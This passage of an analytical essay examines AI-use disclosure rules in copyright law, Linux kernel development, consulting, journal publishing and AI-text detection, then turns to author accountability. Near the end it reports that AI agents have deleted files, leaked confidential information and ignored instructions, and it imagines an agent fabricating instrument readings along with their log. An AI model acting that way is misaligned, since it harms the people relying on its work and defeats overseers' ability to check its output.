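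This reverses a prize committee's priorities. If AI proposes the central idea and a human writes every word, the applicant has nothing to exclude, because copyright doesn't protect ideas. But if AI writes a first draft from the author's notes, the applicant must exclude any substantial AI text that remains, even if every thought in it came from the notes. A machine translation is harder to classify. The author keeps the copyright in the original, but probably has to exclude the translated wording.

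An applicant who does not disclose AI-generated material can lose some or all of the registration. In February 2023 the US Copyright Office cancelled its registration of Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* after learning that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. The Office issued a narrower registration that covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Office would have refused the registration had it known.

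In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist whose copyright application listed an AI system as the sole author of an image. That left in place a 2025 appeals court ruling that copyright requires a human author. Because Thaler claimed no human authorship, the case doesn't settle how much AI help a human author can use.

### Labels on AI-assisted code

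In open-source software, contributors send *patches*, or proposed changes, to maintainers they may never have met, who decide whether to accept them. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the operating system, introduced a label for AI-assisted patches in early 2026 and dropped it within the year.

One reason for wanting a label was a patch to version 6.15 of the Linux kernel. Tom's Hardware reports that a model wrote the whole patch, including its description, and that Sasha Levin, the maintainer who submitted it, didn't disclose this. Other developers reviewed and tested the patch, but it slowed the kernel down. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, admitted that it hadn't been properly reviewed, partly because it had no AI label.

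The new rule required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model version. The penalty was mild: according to the text Pinchart (2026) quotes on the kernel mailing list, failure to comply "may impede the acceptance of your work". In July, Brauner (2026) shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), arguing that naming the model gave its maker free advertising and maintainers little information.

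The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the requirement altogether. He wrote that many people tried to follow it in good faith but not everyone did, and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information. One maintainer in the same discussion gave a reason for wanting it, writing, "I don't care about stats, I care about 'how do I review this patch'". A patch used to show that someone had worked through the problem, and that person could usually explain it. A neat patch written with AI help is weaker evidence of understanding, so a maintainer may want to ask more questions or run more tests.

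The label could do this only if people used it. According to another message on the list, 706 changes in an early test release of version 7.2 had the label, about 5% of the total. The share rose to about 10% of 18,533 changes in version 7.3, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though developers believed that AI use was much higher. Suppose AI had helped with half of all patches and every label was correct. Of every 100 patches, 10 would have a label, and 40 of the other 90 would also have had AI help. An unlabelled patch would then have a 44% chance of being AI-assisted, only slightly below the 50% chance without any labels.

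At their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, Linux kernel maintainers agreed to drop the label, and by early November *AI Coding Assistants* in the kernel documentation no longer included it. Levin wrote the proposal that put the decision into effect. Torvalds defended the change, arguing that developers should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to be open about tools that created "a meaningful amount of content" in a patch. This includes a function written by a chatbot, a translated description, and a file that AI generated and a person cleaned up. Spelling, grammar and mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable, are exempt. Contributors should identify the affected parts, explain how they tested them, and include the prompts or a summary of them. Linuxiac notes that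 these guidelines would stay the same, so the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change.

Under the guidelines, contributors should also mention a tool that found the bug, even if a person wrote the entire fix. This goes further than the Canadian court's rule or the Copyright Office's, neither of which covers AI criticism that a person acted on. Knowing which tool found a bug helps maintainers because other developers may want to use it.

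The main change is where contributors put the information. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but prefer to have this in the cover letter rather than the permanent record of changes. A cover letter reaches the reviewer and has room for detail, but it is less useful to someone who finds a fault years later and wants to know whether a model wrote the line, though mailing-list archives may still have that information.

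LPAR also argues that losing the labels could make Linux's licence unenforceable in the United States, because nobody would know which code is human-written and so protected by copyright. This seems exaggerated, since the kernel contains decades of code written before AI models could program. A one-line label also wouldn't have separated the human and AI parts of a patch. But LPAR is right that a court might one day need a record that today's reviewers have no use for.

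Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence. AI systems may not add this line. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and, as before, take full responsibility for the contribution.

The QEMU project, whose software lets one computer imitate another, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of signature. In 2025 it decided to decline any contribution believed to contain AI-generated content, reasoning that contributors couldn't confidently certify their right to submit it while the law was unsettled. They could still use AI for research or debugging if none of its output ended up in the patch. Posch (2026) says in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI contributions, but gives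 no count. Disclosing that code is AI-generated doesn't make the right to use it any more certain.

Torvalds submitted ten patches in October 2026 that he had made with the AI tool Claude Code. According to Slashdot, citing The New Stack, he said that the model wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation, while he directed it and ran the speed tests himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events. They learned far more from his account than they would have from "Assisted-by: LLM", including which measurements a person had made.

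### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants have no general disclosure rules like those of courts or software projects, so what they must disclose depends largely on the contract. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed an Australian system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The employment department paid about A$440,000 for the review and published it that July.

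Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found about 20 errors in a report Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. They included citations of academic works that don't exist and an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment. The original report didn't mention AI. In October the department published a corrected version whose methodology section disclosed the use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

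The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed. But Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claim hadn't been based on any particular source. If he is right, a person or a model wrote the conclusion first and found support for it afterwards.

According to the disclosure, the department licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account. This reduces the concern that Deloitte sent confidential material to an outside company. It doesn't show that anyone reading the first version knew which passages the tool had helped to write, which they needed to know to decide where to check.

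### Trigger, audience and sanction

| Setting | What triggers the duty | Who receives the information | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts, certification | Filing a document, with or without AI | The judge and the other side | Fines, rejected filings, professional discipline |
| Courts, disclosure orders | Any AI use, or AI-generated content | The judge and the other side | The same |
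| Copyright registration | AI-generated material that is more than *de minimis* | The Copyright Office and the public record | A narrower, cancelled or disregarded registration |
| Linux kernel | A meaningful amount of tool-made content, or a tool that found the bug | The maintainer and other reviewers | Extra scrutiny, delay or rejection |
| Consulting, as in the Deloitte case | Whatever the contract requires | The client, and the public if the client publishes the report | A refund and a damaged reputation |

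The sanctions are hard to compare because they were imposed for different reasons. The *Mata* lawyers were fined for submitting false citations and then defending them, whereas Kashtanova lost protection for pictures whose accuracy was not in dispute. Deloitte gave a refund after errors were discovered, and it is unclear whether it would have been penalized for the missing disclosure if the references had been real.

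### Whether a duty of accuracy is enough

Professionals' responsibility for every error is a good argument against also requiring them to disclose AI use when the recipient cares only about accuracy and someone can check it easily. Legal citations come close to meeting these conditions, because a judge's clerk can find out in minutes whether a case exists.

Deloitte's client was in a weaker position. The department could have looked up the references, but it would have had to redo much of the work it was paying for to check whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Clients usually rely on the consultant's method, and a note on which parts AI drafted would have given the department a reason to ask how the firm had reached its conclusions. A duty of accuracy also tends to take effect only after someone finds a mistake, and in this case an outside academic found one after the report was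 public.

The recipient may also have little time to check the work. A Linux contributor is responsible for the code, but a maintainer still has to review it and benefits from knowing which patches need the most attention. Copyright protection doesn't depend on accuracy, so a flawless AI-written chapter is no easier to protect than a bad one. A client whose confidential papers were put into a chatbot has grounds for complaint even if the resulting advice is correct.

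Disclosure can't replace accuracy either. Even if the first version of Deloitte's report had included the AI note, it would still have attributed an invented quotation to a judge.

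## Why AI use goes undisclosed and what can be checked

Most disclosure rules depend on people reporting their own AI use. Researchers have counted these reports in academic journals and found rates far below most estimates of how many authors use AI. But the difference doesn't show how many authors broke a rule.

### How many authors disclose

Two medical publishers require authors to answer questions about AI when they submit a manuscript. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, examined the answers the BMJ Group received in the months after it introduced its questions in April 2024. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, did the same for the JAMA Network. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) gives updated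 JAMA Network results, in which declared AI use rose from 1.71% of manuscripts in 2023 to 5.97% in late 2025.

Other researchers looked for disclosures in published papers. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched papers from highly ranked journals in many fields. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) searched the acknowledgements in one large medical journal, *JAMA Network Open*. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) read research articles from the first half of 2025.

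| Study | Papers in the denominator | What counted as disclosure | Papers with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Original research submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals, April–November 2024 | Any AI use reported to the journal | 1,431 of 25,114 (5.7%) |
| Perlis and colleagues | All manuscripts, including letters and opinion pieces, submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals, August 2023–October 2025 | Any AI use reported to the journal | 3.3% of more than 105,000 |
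| He and Bu | Papers published from 2023 to early 2025 | Writing help, in the methods or acknowledgements | 76 of 75,172 (0.1%) |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Research articles, research letters and commentaries published January 2022–March 2025 | Writing help from a named language model | 15 of 7,251 (0.2%) |
| Ans and colleagues | Research articles in leading medical-education journals | Any statement about AI use, including that there was none | 51 of 2,046 (2.5%) |

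He and Bu's rate is so low partly because they included many early 2023 papers that authors had finished before ChatGPT came out or soon after, papers from journals with no AI policy, and papers whose authors used no AI. By the first quarter of 2025 the rate had reached 0.43%. The rate in the medical-education journals is higher partly because Ans and colleagues counted software that transcribes interviews, which 12 of the 51 statements mentioned.

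Readers may see fewer disclosures than editors do. In an earlier version of their data, Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*. Wolfrath and colleagues found only 15 published articles in the same journal that disclosed AI help with writing. Even if all 15 came from the last third of their sample, they would make up only about 0.6% of the articles in that third. The two studies counted different uses, and the journal may have rejected many of the papers that declared AI. Some declarations may also have stayed in the submission system and not appeared in the published articles.

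He and Bu's best-known figure is that only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical evidence of it. They divided an estimate of AI use, which must have been about 17%, by the 0.43% disclosure rate. But the 17% comes from the mix of words in a large pool of abstracts, not from a count of papers. AI could have written a sixth of the papers entirely, or it could have helped more lightly with a much larger share. In the second case, the number of AI-assisted papers per disclosure would be well above 40.

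He and Bu also found that AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported this as showing that policies made no difference to disclosure rates, although the comparison didn't measure disclosure. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers in the sample.

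### Why the gap does not count breaches

Many journals exempt some AI use from disclosure, usually grammar correction. Suppose 100 authors submit papers to such a journal, and 60 of them used AI, 40 only to correct grammar and 20 for something they had to disclose. If six authors disclose, 54 used AI without disclosing it, but only 14 to 20 of them broke the journal's rule. The number is 14 if all six who disclosed had to, and 20 if none of them did.

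The second possibility is plausible. In the BMJ Group study, 87% of authors who disclosed AI use said they had used it to improve their writing, and 68% of disclosures to the JAMA Network were for correcting or refining language. Some of these authors may have reported uses that the rules exempt. A disclosure rate of 5.7% can therefore include authors who didn't need to disclose and omit some who should have.

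The usual comparison with surveys makes the gap look even larger. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50–76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. A researcher who asks a chatbot to explain a formula once a month would count toward that figure, but she may have written her latest paper without AI.

Admissions are better evidence that some authors knowingly fail to disclose AI use. Ans and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers that asked whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had, and another 47% said they hadn't but would be willing to. Using AI to draft a section is well above the disclosure threshold at almost any journal that has one.

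The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) compared its authors' declarations of AI use with the results of an AI-detection program. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* reports that the program flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals in 2024. According to infoDOCKET's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025), fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, although AACR required disclosure. The program could not distinguish abstracts written by AI from those translated or edited by it.

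### Confusion and embarrassment

Some authors don't disclose AI use because it never occurs to them that they should. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* describes sessions held with 11 academics to help design DAISY, an online disclosure form. All 11 had used AI in their research, but eight had never written a disclosure. One of them, a professor and journal editor, said of AI language help that "it would never cross my mind to declare that". Later in the session she remembered that she had also asked AI for catchier titles, which she recognised as more than language help.

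Others knew about disclosure but planned to say as little as possible. One participant would keep the description "high level" because of how readers might react. Another worried that a phrase like "used to improve grammar" could hide a much larger contribution. Authors may also forget what AI contributed, as Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment suggests.

Embarrassment is another reason people don't disclose AI use. The DAISY paper cites research by Reif and colleagues in which people judged employees who got help from AI to be less competent and less motivated than those who got help from humans. It also cites work on "AI guilt", the discomfort some people feel about using AI for work they think should take human effort. Students who felt more of this guilt were less willing to report using AI.

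Clearer rules would help the professor who forgot about her titles, but they wouldn't help someone who expects to lose respect by being honest.

### The trust penalty

That expectation seems realistic. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which people judged someone who either disclosed using AI or didn't mention it. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it. The experiments covered jobs including professors, analysts, managers and artists, as well as investment funds. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

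Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory removed the penalty. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether a way of working is proper. A related paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces these doubts to the assumption that a human does the work. If that is right, an author can't remove the penalty just by showing that the result is accurate.

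Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two earlier experiments in which readers were less inclined to believe news when they knew AI had written it. Those experiments tested a more extreme case than partial AI use, since AI wrote the whole text and no journalist vouched for it. The nearest to a contrary result comes from Lingard and colleagues' interviews, in which a detailed account of how authors had checked the AI's output sometimes raised an editor's trust. Journals would learn more from an experiment that compared such an account with a bare admission of AI use and with no disclosure than from another that compared only disclosure with no disclosure.

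The penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes normal, though the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether it will. People who don't disclose AI use benefit if others assume they didn't use any, and that assumption is hard to maintain if AI help is as common as Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for biomedical papers suggests. But Schilke and Reimann also found the penalty when people already knew that AI was involved, so wider awareness may not remove it.

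In the same experiments, people were trusted less when a third party revealed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. A selfish author may still have reason to hide it, because disclosure reduces trust every time, while hiding it does so only if someone finds out.

We can't determine from journal data how much disclosing AI use hurts an author's chances at review. Perlis and colleagues found that declared AI use was more common among manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review than among those accepted or sent back for revision. But Evanko and Di Natale found that papers with AI-flagged abstracts also had a much higher rejection rate before review, and most AI users at those journals had apparently not disclosed it. Weaker papers may involve more AI, in which case editors would have rejected many of them anyway.

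### When hiding pays

A simple model shows what this means for an author who has used AI in a way the journal requires them to report, and who cares only about the consequences. Let *C* be the cost of disclosing, *p* the chance that someone detects hidden use, and *S* the sanction if they do, including the damage to the author's reputation. The author discloses if

*C* < *p* × *S*.

Suppose an author loses 5 units by disclosing AI use and faces a sanction of 30 if caught hiding it, and the chance of detection is 0.1. The expected loss from hiding is 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the author does better by hiding, even though being caught is six times as bad as disclosing. Disclosing would be the better choice if the chance of detection exceeded 5/30, or about 17%. The journal could also make it the better choice by raising the sanction above 50 or reducing the loss from disclosing to below 3.

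Journals have the most direct control over how much an author loses by disclosing. Suppose that 3 of the 5 points come from a harsher review and 2 from readers' reactions after publication. If the reviewers and the deciding editor see the disclosure only after the paper is accepted, the author loses only 2 points. That is less than the expected loss from hiding, so the author discloses, even though detection and punishment haven't changed. If the split were 1 and 4, the author would still lose 4 points by disclosing, and hiding would still be the better choice for the author.

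Delaying every disclosure would deprive reviewers of information they need. A reviewer can judge a paper without knowing that AI polished the English, but should know if AI sorted interview answers into themes. Journals could tell reviewers about any AI use that affects the methods or results and delay only the disclosures about language editing. This would protect authors who write in a second language, who are most at risk if reviewers react badly to AI editing.

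Vague rules also make hiding AI use more attractive. If the author thinks there is only an even chance that an editor would consider the use reportable, the expected loss from hiding it in the example drops from 3 to 1.5. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford quotes a critic, Glynn, who wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because the term has no clear boundary. That would remove one excuse but require disclosure from nearly everyone, including many people whose AI use made no difference to the paper. A narrower exemption with examples would keep most of the benefit.

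The AACR's experience with reviewers fits the model, though the numbers are small. After its journals banned AI from peer review in late 2023, the number of reviews flagged by the detector fell from 46 to 34, then began rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but these figures give 26%. Reviewers may have obeyed at first and then noticed that nothing happened to those who didn't.

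The model leaves out people who disclose because they think they should. There are many of them, since 5.7% of BMJ Group authors disclosed when they had little to gain by it. The model also treats the chance of detection as fixed, but published papers stay available for decades, and a future program may find AI text that today's programs miss. An author with ten undisclosed papers has more to lose from one discovery than the model implies, because a journal that catches one paper may examine the others.

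### What detectors can establish

AI-text detectors usually score a passage, and the user chooses the score above which the detector flags it. The detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-written texts it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts it flags by mistake.

Researchers can measure false positives by testing papers from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody wrote with AI. The AACR did this with Pangram, the program that NeurIPS later used to reject position papers. Pangram flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022 (0.22%), and 0.07% of methods sections. In a study by Wolfrath and colleagues, a different program, Originality.AI, flagged between 0% and 2.2% of *JAMA Network Open* articles from a month before generative AI became popular. These are good results for human text that AI has not edited.

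Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent papers contain AI writing. Evanko and Di Natale don't report it. Wolfrath and colleagues could test only the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed writing help. Originality.AI flagged six of them (40%), but with so few articles the true figure could plausibly be from 16% to 68%. The program looks for articles in which AI wrote more than 10% of the text, so it may have been right not to flag some of the other nine.

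Detectors are least informative on text that mixes human and AI writing. He and Bu tried a third program, ZeroGPT, on 30 abstracts from each month. They suspected that it missed subtler AI use, because its scores for lightly edited or hybrid texts levelled off at low values. None of these studies tested a program on papers where the researchers knew which sentences came from AI. A journal therefore can't look up how likely a detector is to catch an author who rewrote half of an AI draft, and that likelihood would change with each new model.

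Even a detector with known accuracy can wrongly flag many papers if most authors are innocent. Suppose 500 of 10,000 papers contain undisclosed AI drafting. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 450 of them and misses 50. With a 2% false-positive rate, it also flags 190 of the other 9,500, so 30% of the 640 flagged papers are false positives. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Guilty papers flagged | Innocent papers flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
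|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 2% false positives | 450 | 190 | 30% |
| False positives fall to 0.22% | 450 | 21 | 4% |
| Sensitivity falls to 40% | 200 | 190 | 49% |
| 4,000 innocent papers had permitted AI editing, and the detector flags 20% of these | 450 | 910 | 67% |

The last row is the most worrying for journals that exempt editing. In it, the detector flags 800 papers with permitted AI editing and 110 with no AI at all. Those 800 may indeed contain AI text, but their authors broke no rule. Better detectors won't solve this problem unless they can also identify the kind of help an author had. A detector also would not have found the AI-proposed hypothesis in the swallow study, because the ecologist wrote every word herself.

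False positives also affect published estimates of nondisclosure. Originality.AI flagged 195 of the 7,251 *JAMA Network Open* articles, and 189 of those had no disclosure of writing help. If the program's false-positive rate was 1%, about 70 of the flagged articles were false alarms. The rise in flagged articles, from none in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025, is much harder to explain by error. Detectors are therefore better at showing a trend across thousands of papers than at proving that a particular author used AI. A flag on a single paper is a reason to ask for earlier drafts, but an editor who treats it as proof will wrongly punish some people.

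At least one journal, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, has decided not to ask for disclosure of AI use. He and Bu quote its explanation that its office can't screen for AI use consistently. This policy is fairer than punishing only the authors who happen to get caught. But journals can't verify most declarations of competing interests either, and those still help readers when authors are honest.

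### Null declarations

A *null declaration* is an explicit statement that no AI use reached the disclosure threshold. Without one, readers can't tell why a disclosure is missing. If every paper must include either a disclosure or a null declaration, authors can't leave both out because they never thought about AI, and anyone hiding AI use that should be disclosed has to write a false statement.

That should matter even to some authors who would be willing to leave a box blank. In the earlier example, the expected loss was 3 from hiding and 5 from disclosing. If guilt about lying added a loss of 3, hiding would total 6 and disclosing would be the better choice. A false statement is also easier to punish than an omission, because the author can't claim to have overlooked the rule.

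Authors still rarely declare in print that they used no AI. Ans and colleagues found four or five such declarations (their text and table differ) among more than 2,000 medical-education articles. One read "Generative AI was not used for any aspect of this study, including drafting". A statement this broad is risky for an honest author, who may have used a search engine or word processor with AI built in. "We used no AI beyond correcting grammar and spelling" is easier to defend, and it shows readers the limit of the author's AI use.

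The BMJ Group and JAMA Network figures suggest that null declarations won't achieve much on their own. Both publishers required authors to answer questions about AI, so the roughly 95% who reported no use had, in effect, made a null declaration to the editors. Some of those answers were presumably false, and others were correct because the use was exempt. A general question about AI leaves the author to decide which uses count, so a sincere "no" can still mislead the editor.

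### Asking about specific tasks

DAISY is a form meant to fix this. The author rates the level of AI support, from none to high, for six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. The author can add a note to each rating, and also reports which tools were used, what data they were given and how people reviewed the output. The form then produces a statement that the author can edit.

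The researchers asked 31 academics to choose a paper they had worked on and write an AI disclosure for it, first unaided and then with DAISY. The researchers then scored each statement on whether it included six things publishers ask for: the AI tool, its version, where in the paper the author used it, the purpose, the extent of use, and a responsibility statement.

| Measure | Without DAISY | DAISY's own text | DAISY text after editing |
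|---|---|---|---|
| Elements included, out of 6 | 1.90 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Said where in the paper AI was used | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Said how much AI was used | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Stated the purpose | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Comfort with submitting it, out of 10 | 6.68 | 7.16 | 8.00 |

People rarely mentioned where or how much they had used AI unless the form included a question about it. There was no sign that fuller disclosure made authors less comfortable, though the differences in comfort could be due to chance. Fifteen of the 31 authors preferred the edited DAISY statement, nine preferred the one they had written alone, and seven preferred DAISY's unedited text.

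The gain in completeness is partly automatic, because DAISY itself adds some of the missing elements, such as "the authors take responsibility." The order of use may also have contributed, since everyone used DAISY second, after they had already thought about their AI use. Most importantly, the researchers didn't compare the statements with records of what the authors had done, so a complete statement could still be wrong.

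Without DAISY, one participant in the paper disclosed using GPT-4o for grammar edits and stated that the authors had written all the content. With DAISY, the same participant disclosed that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and had generated or revised several figures or tables. If the second statement is accurate, the form uncovered substantive use that the participant had first denied. But the model named also changed, from GPT-4o to "ChatGPT 5.2", which is the example shown in DAISY's form. The participant may have corrected a mistake or copied the example.

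The DAISY form is most likely to help people who are willing to disclose but don't know what to include. One participant realised while filling it in that AI translation was worth reporting. The study can't show whether the form would persuade people who had decided not to disclose, because all participants had agreed to write a disclosure and their answers had no consequences.

### Checking the records behind a declaration

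Journals could also check a random sample of papers, including those that declare no AI use. They would ask authors for earlier drafts and any saved AI conversations and compare these with the declaration. Unlike a detector, this check can reveal that an AI proposed an idea, and it doesn't single out people whose prose resembles a model's. It works only if authors know in advance which records to keep. Authors could still delete a conversation to hide AI use, but a missing record doesn't prove that they did, since honest authors lose files too.

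The incentive model gives a rough estimate of how many papers a journal would need to check. If disclosure carries a loss of 5 and the sanction for hidden use is 30, the chance of detection has to exceed about 17%. If a check uncovers hidden use 80% of the time and hidden use can't be caught any other way, the journal would have to check about 21% of papers. For 1,000 papers, that means 208 checks and, at two hours each, more than 400 hours of work, which few journals could spare. If reviewers didn't see language disclosures until after acceptance and the loss fell to 2, checking about 8% of papers would be enough.

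## Whether disclosure keeps a person answerable

A journal can check an author's records to find out whether a disclosure was accurate. But a paper with an accurate disclosure may still contain an analysis that none of its authors can explain. Publishers usually deal with this by barring AI systems from authorship and holding the human authors responsible for everything in the paper.

### The argument against AI authorship

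In their October 2026 article, Resnik and colleagues defend this position at length. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. An author must be able to take responsibility for the work.
2. An AI system cannot take responsibility.
3. An AI system therefore cannot be an author.
4. The human authors are responsible for the whole work, including the AI's part.

The case for step 1 is that someone has to answer for false data or a flawed analysis. Some critics would drop this requirement because AI now does much of the work that used to earn authorship. Others would name AI systems as authors while people remain answerable. The need for someone to answer doesn't rule out the second proposal, since a paper by three people and a model would still have three people to question. A better defence is that readers treat an author list as a list of people who have agreed to answer for the paper, so the list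 becomes less useful if it includes a system that cannot agree to that.

For step 2, Resnik and colleagues argue that responsibility requires understanding one's duties and being motivated to fulfil them. They see too little evidence that current AI systems have the necessary traits, such as self-awareness or the capacity for guilt, though they acknowledge that philosophers disagree. The step can stand without settling that dispute, because an AI system cannot lose its job, pay damages or retract a paper, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time anyone asks about the work. It can generate an explanation of an analysis, but it faces no consequences if the explanation is false.

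Step 4 is the weakest. Resnik and colleagues illustrate responsibility with a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The parent is responsible because they had a duty to supervise the child, and failing to do so helped cause the damage. A researcher who publishes an AI system's invented measurements without looking at the raw data is much like that parent. But if a careful check would have missed the error, it is hard to say what the researcher failed to do.

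Resnik and colleagues would hold the researcher responsible anyway, because they find it morally indefensible for nobody to be responsible. They concede that a lead scientist doesn't usually take full blame for a student's misconduct, but in that case the student can be blamed. Their argument is a good reason to decide in advance who will answer for AI errors, but it doesn't show that this person could have caught them.

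### Liability, explanation and checking

People can be responsible for work in several ways. They are *liable* if they face the consequences when it is wrong. They can *explain* it if they can give the reasons for its methods and claims. They have *checked* it if they have compared it with something that could have shown it was wrong.

Suppose a vet and a farm manager study whether rubber flooring reduces lameness in dairy cows. The vet examines 400 cows, and the manager has an AI model choose and run the statistical analysis. Neither could reproduce the analysis, but both sign the paper.

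The vet is liable as soon as she agrees to answer for the paper. She has read it several times but hasn't checked the analysis. She can explain how she diagnosed lameness, but not why the model left out cows that the farm sold during the study. That choice could matter, because farms often sell lame cows. If more lame cows were sold from the barn with rubber flooring, excluding them would make the flooring look better than it is. She has no human statistician to ask, so she can only get an explanation from a model, and she can't assess that explanation.

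She can still check parts of the work without learning to reproduce it. She could compare the model's dataset with her original notes, or ask a statistician to run the code on invented data in which flooring makes no difference and see whether the output shows an effect. Being able to explain a method doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it, since a statistician might explain this one perfectly and overlook that the code had swapped the two barns.

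Liability is the easiest to arrange because it takes only a signature. An academic whom a ghostwriting firm promised "complete editorial control" could accept liability without correcting a word. Lawyers who certify that their citations exist at least commit to a specific check.

### Agents that work alone for weeks

When an AI system does most of a project, the person who signs the work leaves more of it unchecked. Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who gives a research agent a project and returns two weeks later. The agent has planned the work, directed other agents and robots, hired a few people for tasks the robots couldn't do, analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist reads the draft, revises it and tells the agent to submit it.

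When an AI agent does much of the research, the paper could have no eligible author, since the agent cannot be one and the scientist may have done too little. Resnik and colleagues would require the scientist to contribute more, for example by auditing the data, proposing another interpretation or repeating an experiment. They would prefer people to be involved from the start. Their solution works best when the extra work also checks the results. Rewriting the introduction might help a scientist qualify as an author, but it would not make the results more reliable.

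They say scientists who use AI agents have a duty to oversee the agent, disclose what it did, and answer for the research after publication. They recommend treating the agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They argue that efficiency shouldn't come at the expense of rigour, in reply to the objection that this much supervision defeats the purpose of an agent designed to work alone. They point out that AI agents have deleted files, shared confidential information and ignored instructions.

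The timing of supervision may matter more than the amount. If an agent discards a tenth of the data on day three, a scientist who reads the paper on day 14 may see only a clean result. If the agent needs approval before it excludes any data, a short review could catch the problem before anything depends on it.

The disclosure should include the agent's name, its version, and exactly what it did, such as whether it designed the experiments or only ran them. Resnik and colleagues also ask for its training data, which users of commercial models generally cannot provide. They suggest giving each agent a tracking number so that other researchers can check whether papers produced with it share an error, but it is unclear when an updated agent should count as a new one.

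A person who answers for research may have to defend it against an allegation of misconduct. US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for reckless conduct, even without intent. Resnik and Hosseini argue that using AI in research without reviewing its output is reckless. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that charging a scientist with misconduct over an AI agent's actions would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on how recklessness differs from negligence.

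A scientist who reviewed the output and missed the error is a harder case. Suppose the agent invented some instrument readings. Comparing them with the instrument's log would expose this, unless the agent also wrote the log. In that case, the scientist could have reviewed everything available and found nothing wrong. The mistake would be the earlier decision to let one system produce both the data and the only record of them.

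### Responsibility statements and verification records

The second round of the global consultation on AI disclosure asks how authors should show that they are accountable. One option is a responsibility statement, which the JAMA Network already requires. According to Weaver and colleagues, supporters think a public statement may make authors reflect and improve their oversight. Opponents call it redundant because authors already confirm their responsibility when they submit.

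A *verification record* is an account of what people checked in the AI's output, how they checked it, and what they could not check. The consultation includes sample texts with increasing detail.

| Type of statement | What the authors report | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility statement | They take full responsibility | Whether anyone checked anything |
| Generic verification | They reviewed and edited all AI-generated content | Who did so, and what they compared it with |
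| "Rigorous" verification | At least two authors reviewed all AI content and verified it against primary sources | Which authors and sources, and what errors they found |
| Descriptive verification | Author A re-ran all analyses with established scripts and compared the results with raw data; Author B compared AI-assisted interpretations with earlier studies | What they couldn't check |

The "rigorous" text describes demanding work, but authors could paste it into almost any paper. The descriptive text is harder to reuse because it describes a particular project. Neither of the consultation's two descriptive examples mentions anything the authors could not check, although the consultation includes a question about whether authors should report this.

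After some further work, the vet's paper could include this record:

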